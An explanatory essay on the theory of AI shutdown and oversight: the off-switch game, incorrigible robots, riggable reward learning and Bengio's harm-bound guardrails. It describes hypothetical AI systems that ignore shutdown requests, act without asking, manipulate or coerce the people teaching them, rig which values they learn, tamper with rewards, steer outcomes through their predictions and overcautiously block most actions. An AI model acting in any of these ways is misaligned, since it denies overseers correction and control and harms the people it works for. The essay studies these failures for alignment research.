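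Such doubt can make asking look unattractive to the file assistant. Deleting the folder now was worth 2 and asking first was worth 4. Suppose the program assigns probability q to taking the answer the wrong way round, leaving the folder alone after a "yes" and deleting it after a "no". If it does this, asking is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (−4) = −2. Overall, asking is worth 4(1 − q) − 2q = 4 − 6q, which is less than 2 once q exceeds one third. Neth shows that any non-zero probability of failing to conditionalize makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

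These three failures matter only if the robot hears the person's answer and then decides for itself what to do. If the person never errs and her veto takes effect automatically, deferring is no worse in any state, so the robot would still defer even if it were risk-averse, judged by the worst case or doubted its own updating. This is a good reason to build a veto that doesn't depend on how the robot interprets it. But when the person does make mistakes, an automatic veto also prevents the robot from correcting them, which gives it a different reason not to ask.

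### Misleading answers

Neth's other main objection applies even if all of Good's premises hold. Suppose Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, but thinks her answer has a probability ε of not matching her real preference. She might be lying or deceiving herself, or a bad connection might turn "yes" into "no". Deferring to her prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × (1 − ε) but gives up an expected benefit of 40.5 × ε. Once ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%, Rob expects to do better by booking without asking. If he is only 60% sure, the threshold is 8/26, or about 31%.

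Good's theorem still holds here, because a robot that defers does more than learn Alice's opinion. It also gives up the option of booking after a "no". With ε at 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7, while booking immediately is worth 40. Listening to Alice and then choosing is also worth 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. A robot can therefore be willing to hear a person's opinion even if it would ignore it.

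A robot with good reason to distrust an answer should arguably overrule it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) allows for something like this. It requires agents not to prevent shutdown requests, but only in specified circumstances, since different behaviour may be desirable in others. Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably overrule Alice if his prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because designers wouldn't have to specify a person's values correctly, and specifying a correct prior over those values is presumably just as hard. To show what could go wrong, Neth borrows Russell's example of a robot that stops climate change by a method that permanently turns the sky orange, and that won't ask people first if it is confident enough that they would approve.

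Designers could make the robot certain that people's answers are accurate. Neth thinks this would handicap it in tasks that require a realistic model of people, such as the negotiation game Diplomacy, so developers would be unlikely to use it for anything important. This objection seems less decisive if designers can keep a realistic model of people and add a separate rule that the system must obey the off switch. But the guarantee would then come from the rule and not from the robot's uncertainty.

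### How much incoherence can deference survive?

Neither *The Off-Switch Game* nor Neth calculates how much incoherence it takes to stop a robot from deferring, but this is easy to calculate in the hotel example. Suppose Alice's answers are always accurate, and Rob works out the value of deferring case by case, as 0.6 × 30 = 18. The same cases imply that booking is worth 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10. But suppose Rob estimates the value of booking directly and gets 10 + d, where d would be 0 if Rob were coherent.

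Rob stops deferring when 10 + d is greater than 18, so it still defers if the discrepancy d is 8 or less. If Rob is 90% sure, it stops when 40 + d is greater than 40.5, so the limit falls to 0.5. In each case, the limit is the expected loss that deferring avoids. The table adds a third case, in which the booking is worth between −1 and 99.

| Credence that Alice wants the hotel | Value of booking | Value of deferring | Largest tolerable d | Credence that would produce this d |
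|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 18 | 8 | 76% |
| 90% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 91% |
| 99% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 | 99.01% |

The last column shows what the discrepancy would look like if it came from Rob's credences. Suppose Rob evaluates deferring using a 90% credence that Alice will approve, but evaluates booking using a credence above 91% that she wants the hotel. Since Alice approves exactly when she wants the hotel, the two credences should be equal. A gap of just over one percentage point is enough to make Rob book without asking.

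The tolerance shrinks faster than Rob's doubt. If q is the probability that the booking is a mistake, the average loss in those cases is 50q, so deferring avoids an expected loss of 50q². Halving the doubt therefore cuts the tolerance to a quarter. Wrong answers from Alice reduce it further. If 1% of her answers are wrong, the tolerance in the 90% case falls from 0.5 to 0.09.

Incoherence can also make a robot more likely to defer. If Rob's direct estimate of the booking's value is too low, deferring looks better by comparison. But a robot that compares many possible actions will tend to pick ones it overrates, even if its errors are random. That is dangerous because overrating an action makes the robot less likely to defer.

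The calculation also offers some reassurance, because Rob fails to ask only when asking would avoid an expected loss of less than d. A small incoherence can therefore cause only a small expected loss, as measured by Rob's own case-by-case credences. If those credences are wrong, the true expected loss could be much larger. *The Off-Switch Game* warns that people will find it hard to correct an agent that is overconfident about the value of its actions. Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible, because that makes it less useful. In the game's simulations, the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence.

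A more promising repair is to calculate the value of acting using the same cases that are used to calculate the value of deferring, which makes d zero by construction. This would help only if the system then based its decision on that value.

### Coherent robots with the wrong model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a coherent robot may ignore shutdown requests because of a programming error. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In Carey's example, a risky action is worth 2 to people with one set of preferences and −50 to people with another, and the two sets are equally likely. A safe action is worth 1 to everyone. The robot also has a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function, which would make it treat the loss of 50 as a gain of 54.

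A faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and the action harms the person, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. Since she can never gain more than 2, she expects to lose overall, whatever she does. A shutdown button doesn't help. The action looks good to the faulty robot under both sets of preferences, so a request to shut down gives it no reason to stop.

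Carey then tries several repairs. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey the button, the person can recommend the safe action and press the button if the robot does something else. This gives her an expected value of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the situation in which the button works, a faulty robot will avoid it. A large reward for shutting down makes correctly programmed robots shut down as well as faulty ones. A simple version of utility indifference works if avoiding the button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if it leaves the robot slightly better off, perhaps because the robot can reuse the button's parts.

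All of these robots are coherent, except that the hard-coded ones obey a fixed rule when someone presses the button. The deference theorem doesn't protect people from the robots' errors because it concerns what a robot expects, and a robot with the wrong reward function or prior can expect the wrong things. Testing may not catch the mistake. Carey describes a robot that can't tell a good action from a bad one. It appears to predict a person's recommendations perfectly, passes a test based on those predictions, and then always takes the bad action. If the good action is shutting down, it will never shut down. Carey therefore recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify, in a system that has no incentive to remove it.

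Carey and Everitt prove that four conditions are enough to make the more general assistance-game robot shutdown aligned, which means that it shuts down whenever carrying on would be worse given what the person has observed:

- the robot's observations tell it the person's values with certainty
- the robot's decision determines whether it shuts down
- the person never requests shutdown when carrying on would be better
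- the robot knows everything else that the person observed

Incoherence threatens the first condition in particular, because a robot that updates badly can become certain of the wrong values. Even when a robot meets all four conditions, the person may not be in control. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user and disobeys her, but still works out what she wants and shuts down when it should.

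They also give an example in which a wrong prior makes a robot of this kind do worse than if it had shut down. The robot manipulates a person in a way that may distort what she says, then tries to infer her real preference from her answer. If it has the wrong theory of the distortion, its expected score is −2/3, compared with 0 for shutting down. A robot that simply asked and obeyed would score 2/3 under either theory. Obedience is safer than inference in this example because it doesn't depend on the robot's model being right.

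### When the robot and the person know different things

So far we have assumed that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They find that a coherent robot with a correct model may still avoid being switched off, even when it shares the goals of a perfectly rational person.

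In their main example, a person wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, but her assistant doesn't. The assistant knows whether its code is legacy or modern, but she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

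If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which yields (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. But the assistant can run legacy code immediately and ask only about modern code. The person still agrees only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best the pair can do, and it requires the assistant to run code without asking her half the time.

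Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the person's information makes its own redundant, and that it never needs to defer if its information makes hers redundant. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant asks about both types of code when the person can see only the first digit of the version number. When she can see the full number, the best policy is to run one type without asking and ask only about the other. Her extra knowledge makes her better at judging that other type, but only if she can infer the type from the request. Letting the assistant send a short message can reduce its deference for similar reasons, but if it can tell her everything it has observed, always deferring is again an optimal policy.

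In this model, the person benefits when the assistant avoids the switch, because the assistant has exactly her goals and the right probabilities. An outsider couldn't easily tell such an assistant from one of Carey's faulty robots, since both expect acting to go well and so act without asking. Nayebi uses an adapted version of the same game and rewards the assistant directly for waiting. This gives up some of the benefit of acting alone in order to get a guarantee that doesn't depend on who knows more.

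### Could designers simply build expected utility maximizers?

If risk aversion and imprecise credences make an AI less willing to ask, perhaps designers should avoid both. Neth calls this suggestion reasonable, but points out that many people are sensitive to risk and ambiguity, and might want AI systems that act for them to be sensitive to these too. This is a real drawback, but it seems worth accepting if the alternative is a system that resists shutdown. Designers could also ask people about their attitudes to risk and include these among the preferences the system should satisfy, without giving the system the same attitudes towards its own choices.

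The suggestion doesn't deal with the other failures. An expected utility maximizer with precise credences can still doubt that it will conditionalize, distrust a person's answers, have the wrong reward function, or know something the person doesn't. It is also unclear how to build one. Developers can train a system to score well on a measure of expected reward, but this doesn't ensure that its credences in related statements agree, or that it bases its choices on them. Committing to expected utility would also rule out some approaches to shutdown, including the incomplete preferences that Benavoli and colleagues allow in their version of the assistance game.

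Neth describes a general dilemma. Assumptions strong enough to prove interesting guarantees about an AI system may not be true of real systems, and weaker assumptions, which are true of more systems, don't prove much. Neth leaves open whether some set of assumptions avoids both problems. The hotel calculation suggests looking for a theorem that allows a limited amount of incoherence. If engineers could show that a robot's estimates were never more than d away from coherence, and that the person's answers were accurate, they could conclude that the robot will defer whenever the expected loss from acting without her is greater than d.

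## Can an incoherent learner steer what it learns to value?

An AI system with incoherent beliefs can steer what it learns to value, but only if its errors depend on its actions and it judges plans by the values it will end up with. Some coherent systems can too, because their designers chose a bad rule for turning evidence into values.

In the off-switch game, the person's preferences were fixed and the robot could only learn them. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, while already trying to score well. The people who teach the agent are part of the world it acts on. If it can influence their answers, or choose whose answers count, it may be able to pick a reward function that is easy to satisfy.

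### Uninfluenceable and unriggable learning

In the paper's model, the agent acts a fixed number of times and observes something after each action. A complete history h lists all its actions and observations, and a policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The agent has a prior ξ over possible environments μ. A learning process ρ is any rule that assigns probabilities P(R | h, ρ) to reward functions R once the history is complete. This definition is broad enough to cover even an agent that writes down its own reward function and then follows it.

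A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. Formally, there must be a fixed rule η that gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that for every complete history

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ),

where the sum runs over environments. The agent conditionalizes on its history to get a posterior over environments, and η converts this into probabilities for reward functions.

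A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change the reward function it expects to end up with. Let g be the history so far. Then the sum

Σ P(h | g, π, ξ) × E[R | h, ρ]

over complete histories must be the same for every policy π. Here E[R | h, ρ] is the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after h.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. When the first formula is substituted into the second, the policy matters only through Σ P(h | g, π, ξ) × P(μ | h, ξ), which is the credence in μ that the agent expects to have at the end. By the law of total probability, this equals P(μ | g, ξ), its current credence in μ, so the policy drops out. The same argument applied to one observation at a time gives the martingale property, which is that the expected reward function after the next observation equals the current one. An agent that conditionalizes can choose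 what evidence to collect, but it can't expect that choice to raise its credence in the reward function it would find easier.

Salow makes a similar argument about people in *The Externalist's Guide to Fishing for Compliments*. Suppose someone hopes to lose her belief in evolution by reading only creationist books. She already expects these books to contain facts that are awkward for evolution, so her current confidence should account for them. Reading the books should lower her confidence only if the facts are more awkward than she expected, and should raise it if they are less awkward.

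### Choosing a career by choosing whom to ask

The paper's main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to become. The parent's answer settles the question. Banking is easier to do well at, so the banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1. The table shows the child's expected reward under three priors.

| Child's prior | Ask mother | Ask father | Learning process |
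|---|---|---|---|
| Parents agree, with either answer equally likely | 5.5 | 5.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| Parents answer independently, each 50–50 | 5.5 | 5.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother will say banker, father will say doctor | 10 | 1 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the child is learning a fact about the world, and either parent can reveal it.

If the parents answer independently, the child still can't make "banker" more likely by choosing whom to ask. But no fact about the environment fixes the right career. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". A child who hears "banker" from its mother becomes certain of the banker reward function. That child could be in this environment, so η must give banker probability 1 here. By the same reasoning, a child who hears "doctor" from its father requires η to give doctor probability 1 here, which is impossible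 because the two probabilities would sum to more than 1.

Under the last prior, the child chooses its own values by choosing which parent to ask. Its beliefs are coherent, and it correctly predicts what each parent will say. The problem is the rule that either parent's answer settles what the child should value.

The child will even give up reward to get the answer it wants. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 from asking her and only 1 from asking its father. Yet asking her leaves the child worse off whichever career is right, with 9 instead of 10 as a banker or 0 instead of 1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts such a sure loss, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

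It isn't always obvious which processes are riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning*, an essay introducing the paper, imagines an AI that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It can ask two guards, one of whom always lies. Asking a guard at random and believing him is a proper learning process, though it often gives the wrong answer. Working out which guard is honest and then asking him seems much better, but the AI can rig this process if it commits itself only once it is sure who is honest. It can stop just short of being sure, or first force the honest guard to give the convenient answer.

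### Why unriggable learning is not enough

An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process, as a chess example in the paper shows. A coin flip decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can choose to swap the rewards but not the sides, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will choose the swap, because losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. The definition of unriggability depends only on the average reward function, so it does not account for the link between the reward and the side the agent is playing.

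Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every history, provided that the set of environments is large enough. With independent parents, for example, the replacement rule η assigns these reward functions, where B is the banker's and D is the doctor's:

- 1.5B − 0.5D if both parents would say banker
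- 1.5D − 0.5B if both would say doctor
- 0.5B + 0.5D if they would disagree

A child who hears "banker" from its mother thinks it equally likely that the father agrees or disagrees. The average of 1.5B − 0.5D and 0.5B + 0.5D is B, as before. The child is now learning a fact about the world, though an odd one. In some cases the construction also needs impossible environments, such as one in which asking the mother changes what the father has already written down. The theorem does little to show that the learner is safe, because the two processes lead to the same behaviour, and the chess player would still swap its rewards.

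A later essay, *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable*, points out that unriggable processes that are influenceable are also fragile. With independent parents, the process is unriggable only because the child thinks each parent is equally likely to say banker. If the child finds its mother's diary and becomes 90% sure that she will say banker, asking her is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, while asking the father is worth 5.5. If the parents were sure to agree, the diary would change both forecasts equally, and the child would gain nothing by choosing which parent to ask.

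### The counterfactual repair

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose designers tell an agent to maximize whatever reward function is in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write its own reward function and put it in the envelope. If the designers instead specify the reward function that would have been in the envelope had they never switched the agent on, nothing the agent puts there changes what it is supposed to maximize.

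The general method is to choose a default policy and ask what the original process would have taught the agent if it had followed that policy. In each environment, the probability of a reward function is

P(R | η, μ) = Σ P(h | default policy, μ) × P(R | h, ρ).

The agent's actual policy doesn't appear in this formula.

The paper tests the repair in a small gridworld. Reaching the money pays 10 under the banker reward function, reaching the stethoscope pays 1 under the doctor reward function, and each step costs 0.1. The father is one step from the start and the mother is two. A standard agent accepts the first answer it gets from either parent, and is split evenly between the careers until it asks. A counterfactual agent has the default policy of going to the mother, so her answer defines the correct career. Both learn by trial and error, with these results:

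| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own reckoning | Standard agent, by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Certain to agree | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the standard agent knows how its parents disagree, it goes to its mother even though it can predict her answer, because the banker reward function counts only once it hears her say "banker". When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them and takes the money while its reward function still counts as undecided. When their answers are independent, it asks its father because he is closer, and half the time his answer differs from the mother's.

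*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) compares the counterfactual method with direct learning, in which the agent treats the intended reward function as a fixed unknown and infers it from what people do and say. Direct learning depends heavily on the designers' model of how people's answers relate to what they want. The agent can't correct this model from data, because it never observes the intended reward. A counterfactual agent can learn how people normally give instructions, but may ignore a real correction that they wouldn't have made under the default policy. Under either method, the agent's incentive to get more information may be strong enough that it interrogates its user by force.

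An uninfluenceable learning process can still teach the agent bad values. An earlier essay, *reward function learning the learning process*, notes that "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite" is uninfluenceable. A reader's comment beneath *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an agent with a fixed reward for making its teacher smile. The agent can't influence its reward function, but it has an incentive to drug the teacher. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by limiting how far a system may change a person's preferences and beliefs.

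### What incoherence adds

The proof that uninfluenceable processes are unriggable assumes that the agent conditionalizes, so it doesn't cover an incoherent agent. But a predictable drift in belief isn't manipulation by itself. Suppose a child has credence 0.5 that it should become a banker, and expects to end up at 0.6 on average whether it asks its mother, its father or nobody. This violates the martingale property, but every choice has the same expected reward, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4, so the child has no reason to prefer one. It will probably end up too confident that it should become a banker, but its choice of whom to ask doesn't affect the expected drift.

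The drift becomes dangerous when it depends on the child's actions. Suppose the parents agree on the right career, but whichever one the child asks misreports it 20% of the time. By phone, the child updates correctly, moving to 0.8 after "banker" and 0.2 after "doctor", for an average of 0.5. By letter, it underreacts to bad news and moves only to 0.4 after "doctor", so the average is 0.6. Phoning is therefore worth 5.5 and writing is worth 6.4, even though a letter contains the same information. Salow describes a human version of this trick, in which someone who knows that typography sways her could print the case for one side in a clean, bold font and the case against it in Comic Sans.

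The child will prefer letters only if two further conditions hold. First, it must somehow detect its own bias, because if it wrongly expects to conditionalize, it will value both methods at 5.5. But an agent that learns by trial and error may not need to understand the bias, since it could find that writing letters leads to higher scores.

Second, the child must score its plans by the credences it will have later. The agents in the paper do this, and for a coherent agent it makes no difference, because its expected future credences match its present ones. For the biased child, they differ. By its present credences, the right career is equally likely to be banking or medicine however it asks, so writing is worth no more than phoning. If it had later decisions to make, it would have a reason to avoid letters, because they could mislead it. A direct learner that scores plans by its present credences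 therefore has no incentive to exploit its own bias, though it may still acquire wrong values by accident. Scoring plans this way seems a more realistic safeguard than requiring every update to be correct.

Incoherence can also make an agent think it can influence what it learns when it can't. Suppose the child is sure that its parents agree, but has credence 0.5 that its mother will say banker and 0.6 that its father will. It will go out of its way to ask its father, because it expects 6.4 from asking him and 5.5 from asking its mother, even though the choice makes no difference to what it learns. The attempt could still do harm if reaching the father were difficult or dangerous.

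Even a coherent agent's credences can drift in a way that a better-informed onlooker could predict, so measurements of drift need careful interpretation. In an example from *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, one throw of a loaded die has an 80% chance of lowering a coherent observer's credence that the die is loaded. Researchers have measured violations of the martingale property in language models, but to show that a model could steer its values, they would also need to compare how its credences drift after different actions.

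Limits on computation may let a learner steer what it learns to value. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* considers a manipulator who tries to change a mathematician's beliefs by proving carefully selected theorems. According to *An Untrollable Mathematician*, the manipulator can drive a computable Bayesian's credence up or down as often as they like by choosing the order of the proofs, using only true statements. An agent that chooses which theorems to prove could perhaps do the same to itself. Sam Eisenstat found a prior that prevents these endless swings. It treats proved statements as a random sequence of announcements, so an undecided statement always keeps at least the probability that it will be announced next. That probability may be very low, so a manipulator could still move the credence a long way, but the beliefs eventually settle on values that don't depend on the order of the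 proofs.

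## Can an approximately Bayesian predictor bound the risk of harm?

An AI system that has learned the wrong values may still be safe to use if a guardrail blocks its harmful actions. A guardrail estimates the probability that a proposed action will cause harm, and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* (February 2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned that we can't risk having a superintelligent AI that makes confidently wrong predictions about harm.

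He and colleagues have since proved two bounds. The first limits the true probability of harm, but only for a guardrail that computes exact Bayesian posteriors and gives the true theory some prior probability. The second limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It allows the posterior to be inexact, but depends on two quantities that nobody can calculate in practice. Under either bound, an approximate predictor can still approve an action that its own credences imply is too risky.

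### The cautious theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of experts whose theories fit the data equally well. One expert has the right theory, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could approve a harmful action if that expert is in the minority. If the committee instead adopts the highest probability of harm that any member gives, its estimate can't be lower than the true probability. Real theories aren't equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues weight each one by its posterior probability.

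Each theory τ has a posterior P(τ | D) given the data D, and gives a probability h(τ) that a proposed action will cause harm. The cautious theory τ′ is the one that maximizes P(τ | D) × h(τ), and the guardrail uses h(τ′) as its estimate.

Suppose the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the case that statisticians call i.i.d. If the true theory τ* has non-zero prior probability and no other theory makes identical predictions, its posterior converges to 1. After some number N of observations it is therefore more probable than any rival. From then on,

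P(τ* | D) × h(τ′) ≥ P(τ′ | D) × h(τ′) ≥ P(τ* | D) × h(τ*).

The first inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the second because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ* | D) gives h(τ′) ≥ h(τ*), so the guardrail's estimate is at least the true probability of harm.

For example, suppose the true theory has a posterior of 0.7 and gives a 1% chance of harm, while its only rival has a posterior of 0.3 and gives 10%. Multiplying each posterior by its chance of harm gives 0.007 and 0.03, so the guardrail uses the rival's 10%. But if the true theory has a posterior of only 0.2 and gives 5%, while the rival has 0.8 and gives 2%, the products are 0.010 and 0.016. The guardrail then uses 2%, less than half the true risk.

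The theorem guarantees that such mistakes eventually stop, but it doesn't give a value for N. Rare harms can make N very large. If the theories in the second example differ only over this risk, it takes about 85 observations of the action, on average, to make them equally probable. If they instead put the risk at 0.05% and 0.02%, it takes nearly 8,800.

### When the data aren't independent

An AI system's observations usually depend on its earlier actions, so they aren't i.i.d. The true theory may then never become more probable than its rivals, but its posterior probability is unlikely to fall close to zero. The same fact protected Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agents, and a small example shows why it holds.

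Suppose the true theory and one rival each have a posterior of 0.5. The true theory gives the next observation an 80% chance of being red, and the rival gives it 40%. By Bayes' rule, the true theory's posterior rises to 2/3 after red and falls to 1/4 otherwise. The inverse of that posterior starts at 2 and becomes 1.5 or 4. Its average under the true theory is 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 2, so it isn't expected to grow. A positive quantity that is never expected to grow has at most a 1-in-k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. Setting k to 20 gives the 5% limit on the chance that the true theory's posterior ever falls twentyfold.

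This step requires coherence (the posteriors sum to 1, as do each theory's predictions) and conditionalization (the updates follow Bayes' rule). If the guardrail counts the observation twice, the true theory's posterior goes to 0.8 after red and 0.1 otherwise. The inverse of that posterior then averages 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 10 = 3, so it is expected to grow by half, and the limit on how far the posterior can fall no longer holds.

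Bengio and colleagues derive two harm bounds from this fact. The weaker bound is the largest product of a theory's posterior and the probability of harm under that theory, divided by δ times the true theory's prior, where δ is the acceptable chance that the bound fails. With δ at 5% and a prior of 1%, this multiplies the product by 2,000, so the bound usually exceeds 100% and is useless.

The stronger bound is the highest harm probability among a set of plausible theories. The guardrail goes through the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the running total. If the posteriors are 0.70, 0.25, 0.04 and 0.01 and α is 0.1, it keeps the first two. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds at every time and for every action.

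With the same δ and prior, α has to be below 0.0005. The guardrail must therefore take some very improbable theories into account, and a single theory that overestimates harm can block an action. For example, the theory that anything people don't understand is harmful could fit a lot of past data. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour to the system.

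If harm has always been recorded correctly so far, the theory that the data show actual harm and the theory that they show recorded harm fit the data equally well, and a small enough α will probably keep both in the set of theories. Keeping both is useful because, if the theory about actual harm counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail could block the first attempt to tamper.

### The exploding bandit

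Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no weights fixes its average reward. The agent starts with equal credence in all 1,024 possible lists and updates by Bayes' rule. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm, so the most rewarding arms are also the most dangerous. Otherwise, an episode lasts for up to 25 pulls, or until the guardrail has rejected every arm. The results come from 10,000 episodes:

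| Guardrail's estimate of harm | What happened |
|---|---|
| The true probability | Almost no deaths at strict limits, many at a 10% limit |
| Average over theories, weighted by posterior | No deaths at strict limits, frequent deaths at looser ones |
| Single cautious theory | Very conservative, though its i.i.d. assumption was false |
| Highest in the set, α near 0 | Almost every action blocked, few deaths, little reward |
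| Highest in the set, α near 1 | Few actions blocked, frequent deaths |

Even a guardrail that uses the true probabilities can allow many deaths, because it limits the risk of each pull rather than the risk of the whole episode. If each pull has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls is about 93%.

The true list has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives no protection unless α is below about 0.001. At larger values, the estimate was still at or above the true risk much more often than the theorem requires. But the overestimates came from safer arms, and when an arm had a 50% chance of exploding, a large α usually led to an underestimate. The simulation also used a problem small enough for exact Bayesian calculation, so it doesn't test what happens when the posterior is only approximate.

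### When the true theory is missing

Both versions of the bound need realizability. Bengio and colleagues show what can go wrong without it, using a guardrail that predicts flips of a fair coin but considers only two theories, each with a prior of one half. Suppose one theory gives heads a 70% chance and the other gives it 30%. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 7/3, and every tail divides them by the same amount. Over time the odds swing without limit in both directions, so the guardrail keeps alternating between near certainty in one theory and near certainty in the other.

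Now suppose that heads means harm. After a run with ten more tails than heads, the odds favour the 30% theory by almost 4,800 to 1. The 30% theory is then also the cautious theory, so the guardrail reports a 30% risk when the true risk is 50%. The guardrail will repeat this mistake infinitely often as it sees more data, even though its credences are coherent and it conditionalizes correctly.

In the i.i.d. case, if the true theory is not among those the predictor considers, the posterior still concentrates on the theories that fit the data best overall. The harm bound can still fail, because a theory can fit nearly all the data well and yet underestimate the probability of a rare disaster. Infra-Bayesianism is an attempt to use credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions, to weaken the requirement that the true theory be included (realizability).

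### Scientist AI

Computing the posterior is another obstacle. When Bengio and colleagues presented the harm bound on the Alignment Forum, a co-author agreed that getting the Bayesian oracle is probably the hard part. The co-author described the goal as a safety case involving proofs, which is less ambitious than a formal proof of safety. In the accompanying post, Bengio notes that estimators can converge on the posterior with more computing power, even without more data.

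Scientist AI is his plan for building such an estimator. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues describe it in four parts.

Contextualization prepares the training data by separating facts from claims. Measurements, proofs and the outputs of programs count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as something a source said, with a phrase such as "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025" before the claim. The system can learn from the record without taking the claim to be true or learning to talk like its author.

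The Predictor is a neural network that takes a statement y and a context x and returns a number Q(y | x). Training pushes this number towards the exact posterior, P(y | x). The Predictor keeps no memory between queries.

The Explainer generates unobserved statements that are relevant to a query. For a mathematical conjecture, it might generate the steps of a proof. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and the system averages over the cases. If the data contain someone's claim, the Explainer must also generate the statement that the claim is true, so the Predictor has to estimate whether the claim is true as well as who would make it.

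The guardrail compares the log-odds of harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it stays silent. If the increase reaches a threshold α (unrelated to the α in the harm bound), the guardrail withholds the answer. For example, raising the probability of harm from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by 0.70. Raising it from one in a million to two in a million increases them by 0.69, so the guardrail treats both doublings of a small risk almost the same.

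Any pursuit of goals happens outside the Predictor, in surrounding software that people can inspect and that the guardrail also checks.

### Training without regard to consequences

Even an accurate predictor could steer the world if its answers influenced what happened. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the chance the Predictor announces, as long as this is between 25% and 75%. The Predictor could drive the number to 5 by forecasting a likely rise when it is below 5 and a likely fall when it is above, and every probability it announced would be correct.

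They therefore require training to be consequence-invariant, which informally means that it must never reward a Predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers can't choose between two versions by seeing which one led to better outcomes in use, though they may include those outcomes as ordinary data in a later training run.

The formal definition uses shuffles of future events that leave the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. A Predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) stays the same when any such shuffle is applied to both x and y. In the example, swapping up and down is such a shuffle. An invariant Predictor that is biased upwards at −3 must be equally biased downwards at 3, so it can't steer the number to 5 from both places. It could still steer the number to 0, which the swap leaves unchanged.

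Consequence invariance doesn't require coherence. The exact posterior has this property, but so does a Predictor that answers 0.6 to every question, including both A and not-A. A partly trained Predictor will almost certainly lack the property, because its errors won't be symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the requirement to the training process, which must treat a Predictor and its shuffled counterpart alike. They acknowledge that this is hard to check from the outside.

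### How likely is a dangerous Predictor?

The designers choose an event H that counts as harm. A Predictor is dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set amount, compared with a Predictor that never answers. The exact posterior determines this increase, so a Predictor doesn't count as safe just because it underestimates harm.

Bengio and colleagues sort Predictors into bands according to their training loss, which measures how far they are from the exact posterior. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make this fraction in any band. They prove that, at every stage of training,

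P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose that in each band, at most one in a million Predictors is dangerous to begin with, and that training multiplies this fraction by at most 50. Then in each band at most 50 in a million are dangerous after training, so the total chance of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.005%, whichever bands training reaches.

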